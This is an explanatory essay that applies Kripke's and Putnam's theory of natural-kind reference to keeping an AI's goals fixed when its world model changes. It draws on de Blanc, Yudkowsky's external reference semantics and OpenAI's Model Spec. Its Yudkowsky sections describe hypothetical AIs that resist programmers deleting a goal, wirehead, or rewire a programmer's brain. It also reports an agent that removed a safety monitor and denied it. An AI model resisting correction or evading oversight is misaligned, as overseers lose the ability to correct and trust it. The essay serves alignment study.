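# Natural-kind reference as a model for preserving human values when the world model changes

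## How did "water" keep its referent when it turned out to be H2O, and why might values do the same?

Every goal depends on a picture of the world. A doctor who wants to relieve pain assumes that the world contains patients who feel pain, and the designer of a thermostat assumes that it contains rooms with temperatures. An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of things and properties the agent uses to describe and predict the world. When a world model improves, the new model often only adds detail. Occasionally, though, it no longer contains the basic things in the old one, and a goal stated in the old terms has nothing left to apply to. This kind of replacement is called ontological change.

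One idea for preserving values when the world model changes comes from the philosophy of language. Speakers in 1750 had badly mistaken ideas about what water is. Chemists later found that it is H2O, yet the word "water" seems to have kept referring to the same stuff. Some philosophers, and some researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), hope that "person", "pain" and "welfare" can keep their referents in the same way.

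*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the clearest example of the problem for machines. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by how the atoms there move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the agent cannot work out which states of the world meet its goal. Formally, the goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to every state in the old model, O0, but none to the states in the new model, O1, that the agent now uses.

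People have the same problem. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a short entry on a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild motives that made sense only on the old view. For machines, de Blanc proposed a mathematical map from the new model's states back to the old ones, but also suggested finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Water is a good first case because the change went so smoothly that hardly anyone noticed a problem.

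### When a word stands for a description

A word's referent is what it picks out in the world, as opposed to what its users believe about it. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers accepted the description theory, which says that a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, held this view about names, so that "Aristotle" would be short for something like "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great". Later writers replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions and required the referent to satisfy enough of them.

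The traditional account explained words for kinds of thing in the same way. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) summarized its definition of "lemon" as a list of properties, P1 to Pn. On this account, it is true by definition that lemons have each property and that anything with all of them is a lemon.

Even the theory's best-known critic, Kripke (1980), called the arguments for it "really very powerful" in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from 1970. The theory explains how people can talk about Napoleon even though nobody alive can point to him. It also explains how people can learn something by finding out that two names refer to the same thing. "Hesperus" was a name for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and astronomers later discovered that both are Venus. If each name has its own description, this discovery was informative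 because it showed that both descriptions fit one object.

The description theory of reference runs into difficulty when scientific theories change. Suppose that "water", for an educated speaker in 1750, was short for a description that included being one of the basic elements. Nothing in any lake fits that description, so the speaker was referring to nothing. A cluster version of the theory can absorb one false item, but it has trouble when the tests for being water change wholesale. And if a new description means a new meaning, then a chemist who wrote "water is an element" and a later one who wrote "water is a compound" did not disagree, because they were talking about different things.

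This would be an oddity in a history of chemistry, but a disaster in an agent. If an agent's goals are defined by words that work like this, then whenever it learns something basic about what it values, it either loses the goal or acquires a different one under the same name.

### Samples and chains of use

Kripke's main argument against the description theory was that people can refer to something even when they are wrong about nearly everything to do with it. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If an unknown man named Schmidt had done the work and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript, Schmidt would fit that description, and the description theory would imply that when these people talk about Gödel, they are really talking about Schmidt. That seems plainly false. Similarly, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as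 the discoverer of the axioms that bear his name. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, yet "Peano" does not refer to Dedekind. People can also refer to someone they know too little about to single out. Someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist or something still refers to Feynman, although thousands of people fit that description.

Kripke's replacement has two parts. First, someone names a thing in an initial "baptism", by pointing to it or describing it. Then the name passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A speaker late in this chain may not remember where the name came from and may have only false beliefs about its bearer, but the name still refers to that bearer because the chain leads back to it.

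Kripke called this a better picture rather than a theory, because not every causal chain preserves a name's reference. "Santa Claus" can be traced back to a real saint, but children who use the name are not talking about him.

Words for natural kinds work in much the same way on this view. A natural kind is a grouping found in the world whose members share features because of a common underlying feature, the kind's hidden nature (philosophers often say "essence"). Kripke imagined a baptism of gold in which someone points at some pieces of metal and declares that gold is the substance exemplified by them, "or at any rate, by almost all of them". These pieces are the samples that fix the referent, and "almost" allows for a lump of iron pyrites in the pile. People recognise gold by its yellowness, shine and weight, but these marks can mislead. Suppose that a trick of the atmosphere around the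 world's gold mines made a blue metal look yellow. Once the illusion was exposed, people would conclude that gold is blue, not that there had never been any gold. Pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold, because its hidden nature is different.

People had always used the word "gold" for whatever their samples were, so chemists did not change its meaning when they found that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Finding out what the samples were was, in Kripke's phrase, "part of the original enterprise". Views of this kind are called causal theories of reference. They hold that a word refers to what its users are causally connected to through samples and a chain of use, even if their beliefs about it are wrong.

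### Twin Earth

The most famous argument for applying this to water is a thought experiment in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The one difference is the liquid in its lakes and rivers, which has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water".

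A spaceship from Earth arrives on Twin Earth, and its crew at first assume that "water" means the same there as it does at home. They then analyse the liquid and report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. A description theorist can still accept this, because by then each planet's chemists could describe their own liquid by its formula.

Putnam then set the case in 1750, before chemistry had developed on either planet. Oscar, an ordinary speaker on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth can be exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings, so that any description one would give of what he calls "water", the other would give too. Putnam argued that Oscar's word nonetheless referred to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and his twin's to XYZ, though their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. Since the men differ only in the liquid around them, he concluded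 that descriptions in the head don't settle what words refer to, or as he put it, that meanings "just ain't in the head".

Putnam defended this verdict by explaining what happens when someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The speaker assumes that the liquid in the glass stands in a certain relation, *same liquid as*, to most of what other people have called water. (If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.) Being water means standing in that relation to the samples. Scientists have to find out whether two liquids stand in that relation, which can take an indefinite amount of investigation, and later work can overturn their answer. A speaker in 1750 could therefore rely on the relation without knowing what it consists in. If Oscar had travelled to Twin Earth, he would have mistakenly called XYZ "water", and his descendants could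 have corrected the mistake.

This argument rests a good deal on intuition about what people would say, and Putnam tried to support it with a case about Archimedes. He imagined a piece of metal that passed every test for gold known in ancient Greece but was not gold. If Archimedes saw that it separated into two metals when melted, or that it conducted differently from the rest of his gold, he would begin to suspect that it was not gold, Putnam argued, before hearing any modern theory. If so, Archimedes had used his word for gold to mean a metal with a certain nature, not whatever passed the tests. Putnam admitted that nobody can be certain how ancient Greek words worked. What "water" refers to depends partly on what its speakers were prepared to defer to, and people who use the word "welfare" could differ in this respect.

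Speakers also defer to each other. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he used the word "elm" he referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only a few people need to know how to test for it. Experts cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1750 no expert could have told H2O from XYZ. In that case, the samples themselves must have fixed what "water" referred to.

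The broad view that facts outside the head help settle what words mean is called externalism, and it is now widely accepted. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman. Philosophers still disagree about the details.

### The same stuff in every possible world

Kripke and Putnam added a claim about how words like "water" behave when people talk about what might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as a term that designates the same object in every possible world (a way things could have gone) in which that object exists, and never designates anything else. "Hesperus" is a rigid designator of Venus, but "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" is not, because it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus.

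Putnam gave two rules to choose between for "water". Both concern any world W and a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water".

- World-relative: a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in W.
- Rigid: a thing in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in the actual world.

If a world has XYZ in its lakes, the world-relative rule says that water is XYZ in that world, while the rigid rule says that those lakes contain no water. Putnam and Kripke both chose the rigid rule, which implies that water could not have been anything but H2O, even though people needed experiments to discover that water is H2O.

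The choice between these readings matters to an agent with goals, because planning means comparing ways the world could go. If the goal is a plentiful supply of water on the world-relative reading, the agent could succeed by draining the lakes and filling them with another liquid, provided that people in that future pointed to that liquid as "water". Similarly, an agent with the goal of promoting welfare could succeed by replacing welfare with something else that people would then call "welfare". Neither plan would succeed on the rigid reading, because the samples people have now would still set the standard.

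Putnam later backed away from the claim that water is H2O in every possible world. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, traces the retreat. By 1980 Putnam thought the claim too strong, and by 1990 he rejected this sort of necessity outright. He now counted two samples as the same substance if they obeyed the same laws of nature, and he came to stress that what counts as a kind depends partly on people's interests. McDowell argues that the retreat matters even for changes of theory in the actual world, because without a single, general notion of "same substance" that holds across theories, nothing guarantees that a scientific word keeps its referent when the theory changes. If that is right, the story about water depends on the substantial assumption that the world comes already divided into kinds.

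### The comparison with values

Heat is the case closest to de Blanc's agent. On Kripke's account, people first picked out heat by the sensation it produces in them, and physicists later found that the motion of molecules produces that sensation. Because the sensation had fixed what the word referred to, its reference did not depend on a theory about molecules. De Blanc's agent had a problem because its goal was a formula over classical atoms. If its designers had tied the goal to samples, such as rooms at the right warmth, the agent could have looked for the quantity in the new model that those rooms share.

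The hope is that values can work like that. Spelled out, with pain as the example, the argument has five premises:

1. Samples fix what a value word refers to. People learn "pain" from burns and toothaches, and not from a definition.
2. The samples share a hidden nature.
3. The word refers to that nature, and not to the marks by which people recognise it.
4. A better world model still contains that nature, perhaps under another name or as an arrangement of smaller things.
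5. That nature is what we care about.

If all five are true, an agent that moves to a better world model keeps its goal but still has to find the old referent in the new model.

Each premise can fail for its own reasons. The first fails for any value word that abbreviates a description, as "hunter" just means one who hunts. The second fails if the samples have nothing in common beneath the surface. It needs rewording if they form a property cluster kind, in which some mechanism keeps many properties occurring together but no single property is required. Even if the samples share a hidden nature, the word may not refer to it. Putnam himself allowed that people might call XYZ "water" when they are using it as water. In that use, the word refers to whatever fills a role, such as quenching thirst, and not specifically to the realiser, the thing that in fact fills it (H2O). The fourth premise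 held easily for water because modern chemistry includes H2O. It could have failed for de Blanc's agent, because the quantum model might have contained nothing that the old goal was about.

Unlike the others, the fifth premise has no support in Kripke or Putnam. Their theory is about what words refer to, and a word can keep its referent even when people find that the referent was never what mattered to them. People do sometimes care about a thing's underlying nature. As Putnam pointed out, most want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not merely to look like it. But learning that the liquid in the glass was XYZ would not by itself give a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth a reason to put it down.

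## How could an AI's goal refer to something instead of describing it?

Ten years before de Blanc described the problem, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* a kind of goal that works much as the word "water" does on Kripke and Putnam's account. The Singularity Institute published the work as a design for "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that would benefit people. The design is mainly of historical interest because developers now train their models instead of writing goals into them, but it is the early proposal most like natural-kind reference.

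Yudkowsky called the idea external reference semantics. An AI built this way treats its top-level goals as possibly mistaken hypotheses about what Friendliness is.

### By label, by description or by reference

Suppose that the programmers' best description of Friendliness so far is that a Friendly AI fulfils requests and doesn't override anyone's will. Yudkowsky distinguished three ways in which the AI could hold this as a goal:

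- **By label.** The AI tries to achieve whatever its stored concept "Friendliness" contains.
- **By description.** The AI tries to fulfil requests and avoid overriding anyone's will.
- **By reference.** The AI tries to achieve something outside itself, which that description approximates.

These may all usually lead to the same behaviour, because the AI has only one description to act on. The behaviour differs when the AI could change the stored concept, or when the programmers want to change it.

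An AI that holds its goal by label can cheat by replacing the concept's content with something easy, such as keeping one light switched on. Keeping the light on would then satisfy the goal. Yudkowsky classed this as wireheading, in which an agent pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself. The world-relative reading of "water" has the same flaw.

Holding the goal by description closes this loophole, because the AI judges every future by the description it has now. But it also judges the programmers' corrections that way. Suppose the AI has goals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers try to delete G3. If the AI lets them, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, which fulfils two of its three current goals. If it stops them, it can fulfil all three, so it has a reason to stop them even if G3 was a typing error.

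Agents don't have this problem with goals that are only means to an end. A driver who takes a road to get to the airport will abandon it on learning that it leads to the docks. Similarly, an AI that holds its top-level goal by reference has reason to follow its description of the goal only if the description is right about the referent. When the programmers say the description is wrong, they give the AI evidence about what its goal has referred to all along, so it has a reason to listen. The AI also has nothing to gain by tampering with the concept. As Yudkowsky pointed out, an AI could change the colour stored in its concept "sky" to green, but this wouldn't change the sky itself.

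Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with short dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI holds this goal by description and refuses correction, because a revised goal would lead to fewer copies. The second has a higher goal, the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system, and offers to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction. The third treats the programmer's words as evidence of what a sane programmer would want. It accepts the correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest. Only the final version, which has better external reference and some extra safeguards, remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before and asks before acting.

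The brain-rewiring AI shows why designers can't get external reference just by assigning a probability to each goal. Some signal has to raise and lower those probabilities, and Yudkowsky warned that in a careless design the AI would pursue the signal itself.

### Learning from the programmers

Yudkowsky gave a worked example of how an AI could learn about its goal from what the programmers say. The AI is considering an action X and thinks it 90% likely that X is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve of a Friendly action 80% of the time, and to approve of an unfriendly one by mistake only 1% of the time. It also expects them to object to 90% of unfriendly actions and to almost no Friendly ones. In 100,000 possible worlds, this gives:

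| Programmers' response | X is Friendly | X is unfriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, given the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Object | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

X is Friendly in 72,000 (99.86%) of the 72,100 worlds where the programmers approve. Silence is also slight evidence that X is Friendly. X is Friendly in 17,991 (95.24%) of the 18,891 worlds where the programmers say nothing. Yudkowsky had not intended this result, which comes from the assumption that people speak up more often about bad actions than good ones.

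Given the same numbers, the AI should want to hear from the programmers. If it goes ahead without consulting them, it does something unfriendly in 10,000 worlds. If it consults them and holds back only when they object, it does something unfriendly in 1,000 worlds and misses 9 good actions. It would gain nothing by cutting the cable to their keyboard, because silence would then be equally likely whether or not X was Friendly, and the probability that X was Friendly would stay at 90%.

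However, the AI's estimates of how reliable the programmers are initially come from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular and replied that a circular claim can still be true. But the circularity limits how much the AI can trust them. Suppose the AI reads about human nature and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers have overstated their confidence in everything. Nothing they say can then raise its confidence above 99.8%, so even the 99.86% in the table would be too high. A deliberate lie would be much worse, because people who lied about one thing may also have lied about how to check for lies. Yudkowsky thought this could invalidate nearly everything the AI had learned about its goal.

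Water is easier in this respect because a chemist can test a sample from a lake without trusting whoever taught them the word "water". A young AI of this kind has little to go on except its programmers' testimony.

Yudkowsky also estimated how likely a plan is to achieve the real goal. If a future has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, he put the chance that the future is really Friendly at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But this is only the chance that the description is right and the future fits it. A future can also turn out well when the description is wrong. If q is the chance of that, and the two 90% figures are independent, the full probability is

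0.81 + 0.10 × q,

which lies anywhere between 81% and 91%.

The missing term can change which plan the AI should choose. Yudkowsky argued that doubt about the description mostly cancels out when an AI compares plans, because it applies about equally to all of them. The main exception he gave was a plan that would stop the AI from learning more about its goal. But plans can also differ in q. Suppose one plan makes small changes that people could live with even if the description is wrong, while another rebuilds the world to match the description. If q is 0.8 for the cautious plan and zero for the drastic one, their chances of success are 89% and 81%, but an AI that used only the product would rate them equal.

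### De Blanc's translation between models

External reference gives an agent a way to cope with ontological change. An agent whose goal is about classical atoms could treat the atoms as part of a description and look for a better description in its quantum model. The difficulty is that the programmers may not be able to help. If the agent asks whether some quantum state is Friendly, they may have no idea. (Alignment researchers now discuss a related difficulty as the pointers problem.)

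De Blanc proposed a method that doesn't depend on anyone's answer. He wanted to keep the goal about the world and translate it when the agent's model changes. He also considered defining the goal over the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever model the agent uses. But designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

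The translation runs backwards, from the new model to the old one. For each state s in the new model O1, a map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state t in the old model O0. The agent then values the new state by averaging over the old ones:

new utility of s = sum over all t of φ(t given s) × U(t).

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are labeled, and he wanted models with nearly the same structure to match up nearly one to one. He therefore added a second map, from old states to new ones, and looked for maps that let each model simulate the other. To test this, the agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.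 The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. A program adds up the mismatches and adjusts both maps until no small change reduces the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers the corridor has five places.

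The best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It mapped the new second and fourth places to the old second and third. The middle place had no counterpart, and the program split it almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for the old second place and 0.496 for the old third. The translated goal has a utility of 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

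This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, the translated utility would be 1 in the new second place and 0.503 in the middle. The agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success, though the original goal did not allow for partial success. De Blanc noted that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle place maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and more often to one of its neighbours.

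The method also works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. De Blanc called it ad hoc and hoped others would find something better.

Yudkowsky's proposal needs a referent in the world and some source of evidence about it, while de Blanc's needs only two models that behave alike. Suppose an agent's old model contained water and its new one contained XYZ, and the two liquids responded identically to everything the agent could do or sense. De Blanc's translation would treat XYZ as water. In the terms of the philosophical debate, it preserves the role and ignores the realiser, the substance that fills the role. An AI with Yudkowsky's kind of goal could still investigate whether XYZ was what its programmers had meant.

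The translation also doesn't warn the agent when the goal's object has disappeared, because the program returns the best available match even if that match is poor. De Blanc expected the models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but an old model can be badly wrong about the thing the goal concerned. If the method were applied to a believer who had lost faith in God, it would still find some state of a godless world to stand in for doing God's will. A sensible agent would check how much mismatch remained and, if there was a lot, stop to ask for guidance.

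### The Model Spec

Developers today train a language model on large amounts of text, and then on examples and feedback, until it behaves roughly as they want, rather than giving it a goal in either of these forms. The nearest thing to a written goal is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to match, while also revising the document itself. The model thus approximates a document that itself approximates what OpenAI wants.

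OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec has something in common with external reference, because it treats instructions as evidence of what people value, and ordinarily as the clearest evidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond their instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. Past conversations and other context are also evidence of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

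*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI rejecting two simpler policies: following instructions only literally and optimising for immediate approval. The literal model resembles Yudkowsky's AI with a fixed description, and the approval-seeking model resembles the one that aimed to rewire its programmer. OpenAI also wants models to check before risky steps. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

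The resemblance is limited because OpenAI doesn't want a model to act on its own theory of what people value. A model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or that treats its prediction of a later choice as a choice the person has already made. KIberblick reports a similar rule that preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In Yudkowsky's scheme, an instruction is evidence that enough contrary evidence can outweigh, while under the Spec it also has authority.

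Yudkowsky's AI accepts correction because it is unsure of its goal, so its reason to accept correction weakens as it becomes more confident. OpenAI instead makes support for oversight, correction and shutdown a requirement in its own right. That seems wise, because a model most needs correcting when it is confident and wrong.

All this describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Good behaviour in ordinary use would not show how a trained model holds its goals, because goals held by label, by description and by reference can all produce that behaviour.

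### What the hypotheses are about

A programmer's approval counts as evidence only if it is evidence of something. Yudkowsky expected an AI to ask eventually how its programmers know about Friendliness, and he explored the question with a more mundane goal that he called Travelness. Programmers tell a traffic-control AI that getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour is Travelly, then say the same of vehicle 4,384, and so on. If the programmers all die before mentioning vehicle 4,145, does the AI have any reason to move it?

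The programmers' earlier statements are a guide to vehicle 4,145 if Travelness follows a pattern. The AI might assume that what is Travelly today will be Travelly tomorrow, or that one simple rule covers all the vehicles. It might also study the programmers and find that they had a general rule about vehicles in mind when they made each statement. But if Travelness is just whatever the programmers say at the moment, their earlier statements are no guide. Yudkowsky thought that almost any AI would form some expectation, but an AI could expect a pattern where none exists.

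The comparison with water requires more than the AI finding a rule in the programmers' heads. Everyone in 1750 could be wrong about water because its nature did not depend on what anyone thought. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted an ideal AI to do the Friendly thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was, so the referent could not simply be their current opinion. He hoped that if people improved every part of their moral reasoning, it would converge closely enough to provide a referent.

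The calculation with 100,000 worlds assumed that "Friendly" has a referent, because it sorted every world into those where X is Friendly and those where it isn't. If nothing determines which group a world belongs to, the AI can still do the arithmetic, but the resulting 99.86% isn't the probability of anything.

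## What must be true of the samples and of the world for a hidden nature to be the referent?

The programmers in Yudkowsky's scheme had to teach an AI about Friendliness through examples and corrections. People learn "water" from examples too, but examples can give a word a hidden nature as its referent only if something about the speaker determines which kind the examples stand for and the world contains a kind that unites them.

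### Which kind does the speaker mean?

A glass of water is also a glass of liquid, a drink and a sample of hydrogen. A speaker who points to it and says "this is water" makes the same gesture whichever of these they have in mind. Putnam's speaker avoided the difficulty by meaning "the same liquid as this", but that relies heavily on the description "liquid" to specify which kind is meant.

Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what makes someone name the stuff as water and not as a liquid or a drink. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny gave the example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, takes the problem to suggest that the causal theory ultimately depends on some unexplained intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about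 one thing and not another.

The usual repair adds a partial description to the samples. *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (Stanford and Kitcher 2000) gives a detailed version, which Schloeder quotes in full in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* Speakers start with samples, foils (things that don't belong to the kind) and a list of properties. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps to cause each of those properties in each sample, provided that no foil has that constitution.

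Suppose a speaker in 1750 takes samples from a lake, a well and a rain barrel. The foils are lamp oil and mercury, and the listed properties are being clear, quenching thirst and putting out fires. The foils rule out "liquid", because both are liquids, and "contains hydrogen", because oil does too. "Drink" is ruled out because it describes a use, not an inner constitution, which leaves H2O. But if the speaker had chosen red wine as a foil, H2O would have been ruled out as well, because wine is mostly water. On a strict reading of the definition, "water" would then have referred to nothing.

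This repair makes reference depend partly on descriptions again, which brings back some of the description theory's problems. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, people would conclude that cats aren't animals, not that there are no cats. But if the first speakers named cats as "that species of animal", demons don't fit the description and "cat" refers to nothing. The words in the description also need referents. If "animal" got its referent with the help of another description, the words in that description need referents too.

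The description in an agent's goal is part of its old world model. If its designers pointed to some people and specified "the kind of being with a soul", and the agent's new model contains no souls, the goal no longer refers to anything, just as if it had been defined by description alone. A vaguer description, such as "that kind of thing", is less likely to turn out false but leaves more kinds that the goal could refer to, so designers have to trade the risk of a false description against the risk of an ambiguous one.

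Schloeder also reports a reply that needs no description, on which the word refers to the property that explains most of what the speaker perceives in the sample. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, its hunting and its general shape, whereas being a mammal explains much less, so "cat" refers to cats. This view requires less of the speaker but assumes more about the world, because there must be one property that explains most of the rest.

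Schloeder doubts that earlier use settles every case. Before IVF allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to bear the child, nobody needed to decide which of them "mother" referred to. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, respond to the qua problem by giving future theorists a role in settling what today's words refer to. That may be reasonable for chemistry, but it would be a risky way to define an AI's goal, because an AI that could influence those theorists could also influence what its goal had been all along.

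### Labelled examples of happiness

Designers face the qua problem whenever they teach an AI a value by labelling examples. Suppose they show it thousands of video clips of people, each labelled "happy" or "unhappy". The people in the happy clips share happiness, if the labels are right, but they probably also share smiles, relaxed voices and good lighting. If every happy person in the clips smiles and no unhappy person does, the clips don't determine whether the label means happiness or smiling.

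The designers can help rule out properties such as smiling by adding foils, such as clips of actors with forced smiles, labelled "unhappy", and of people weeping with joy, labelled "happy". But no foil can rule out the property of being someone these labellers would call happy, because that property fits every label, including any mistaken ones that happiness doesn't fit.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask how a machine's outputs could refer to anything. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants as high or low risk. Kripke's account doesn't apply directly, because SmartCredit never points to anything or intends to use a word as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for something more general than a baptism that could fix reference, and they find it in training. Programmers label past borrowers "high risk"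 or "low risk", score the network on how well it matches the labels, and adjust it to match them better. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors the network's "high risk" output to the property of being high risk.

A label can stand for the property that the cases share or for the one that the labeller meant. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels three reliable borrowers "high risk" by mistake. The borrowers with that label then share only the odd property of either being high risk or being one of those three people. If Pat also invents some borrowers to get more data, there is no fact about whether they would have repaid their loans, only what Pat thinks. Pat's intention gives a more sensible answer in both cases. But if a machine's labels get their reference from human intentions, that reference is unclear wherever the intentions are. If a thousand people label examples of harm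 and mean somewhat different things by it, their intentions don't pick out a single property.

The scoring rule used in training matters too. Suppose SmartCredit assigns a 0.1% chance of being high risk to a borrower who is in fact high risk, when it could have assigned 1%. The Brier score, a common measure of such errors, penalises the 0.1% estimate less than 2% more than the 1% estimate, while log loss, another common measure, penalises it 50% more. Training with these rules can therefore produce networks that behave differently. If bitcoin speculators were especially hard for SmartCredit to assess, its output might be read as "high risk" or as "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

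Cappelen and Dever settle such choices by asking which reading would give the system's users the most knowledge. They adapt this rule from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who applied it to the knowledge of the speaker being interpreted. The rule is sensible for reading a credit score, but it helps less with an agent, because choosing a reading doesn't change what the network does. An AI could count as referring to happiness under this rule and still fill the world with forced smiles. It would be wrong about happiness, just as Oscar would have been wrong to call XYZ "water". Whether it corrected itself would depend on whether it treated its own classifications as fallible, as Yudkowsky's external reference requires.

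Cappelen and Dever describe a harder case, in which a cancer detector keeps adjusting its categories after training until it largely disagrees with its original labels. It may have learned to detect cancers that the labellers missed. It may have moved to a better category because "cancer" lumps together different diseases. Or it may have drifted to some medically useless pattern in blood chemistry. They conclude that no simple application of Kripke's account can determine whether its outputs are still about cancer. Likewise, if a happiness detector came to disagree with its labels, its designers couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether it had improved or drifted.

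Designers also cannot infer what a system detects from what they reward. Cappelen and Dever imagine loan software trained only on the overall health of a bank's finances. They argue that saying the software looks for loans that improve those finances confuses what it detects with why it detects it. A human adviser with the same brief would look for some feature of the applications, and the bank would want to know which one. Similarly, an AI that people reward for making them happy might track a feature that nobody has identified.

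### What holds a kind together?

Even if a speaker has clearly singled out a kind, that kind must exist for the term to refer to it. On the simplest account, things form a kind because they share a microstructure, which works well for gold and water.

The requirement that a kind have a hidden internal structure works badly for living things. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, points out that biological species don't seem to have any internal property that could serve as their essence. Yet biologists can learn something from a few tigers and expect it to be true of the next one. If values needed a microstructure to be kinds, few would qualify.

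In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) defended a looser account, on which species are homeostatic property cluster kinds. A member can lack some of the properties in the cluster, so a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. The kinds are homeostatic because mechanisms keep their properties together, and Boyd counted those mechanisms as part of what defines the kind. In a species that reproduces sexually, for example, interbreeding spreads genes through the population, which helps keep its members alike in body and behaviour. Scientists have to discover which properties and mechanisms count, and how much.

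Some animals fall between two species, and on Boyd's account there may be no right answer about which one they belong to. He accepted this because new species develop through intermediate populations, so a definition that drew a sharp line would misrepresent how evolution works. Similarly, an agent whose goal concerned a cluster kind would sometimes face cases where there was no right answer about whether the goal applied. Drawing a sharp line in those cases would add something to the goal, so the agent ought to consult people first.

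Boyd also thought that kinds differ in how much of their definition comes from nature. Convention contributes little to the definition of "gene" and almost everything to that of "fish fork". "Legally married in New York State" is a mixture, because it involves consent, which is partly psychological, and properly ordained clergy, which is largely conventional. An agent could investigate what consent is, but it would have to ask people what they had agreed to count as a valid ceremony. Many value words look like similar mixtures.

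The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that social kinds aren't natural, because people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd replied that classification can have a profound causal effect on people without making it true by definition that they belong to a kind. That seems right about kinds, but the causal effect is a problem if a powerful AI does the classifying. People who are repeatedly told they are happy may start to talk and behave like the AI's samples, which would make its classifications look more accurate than they were.

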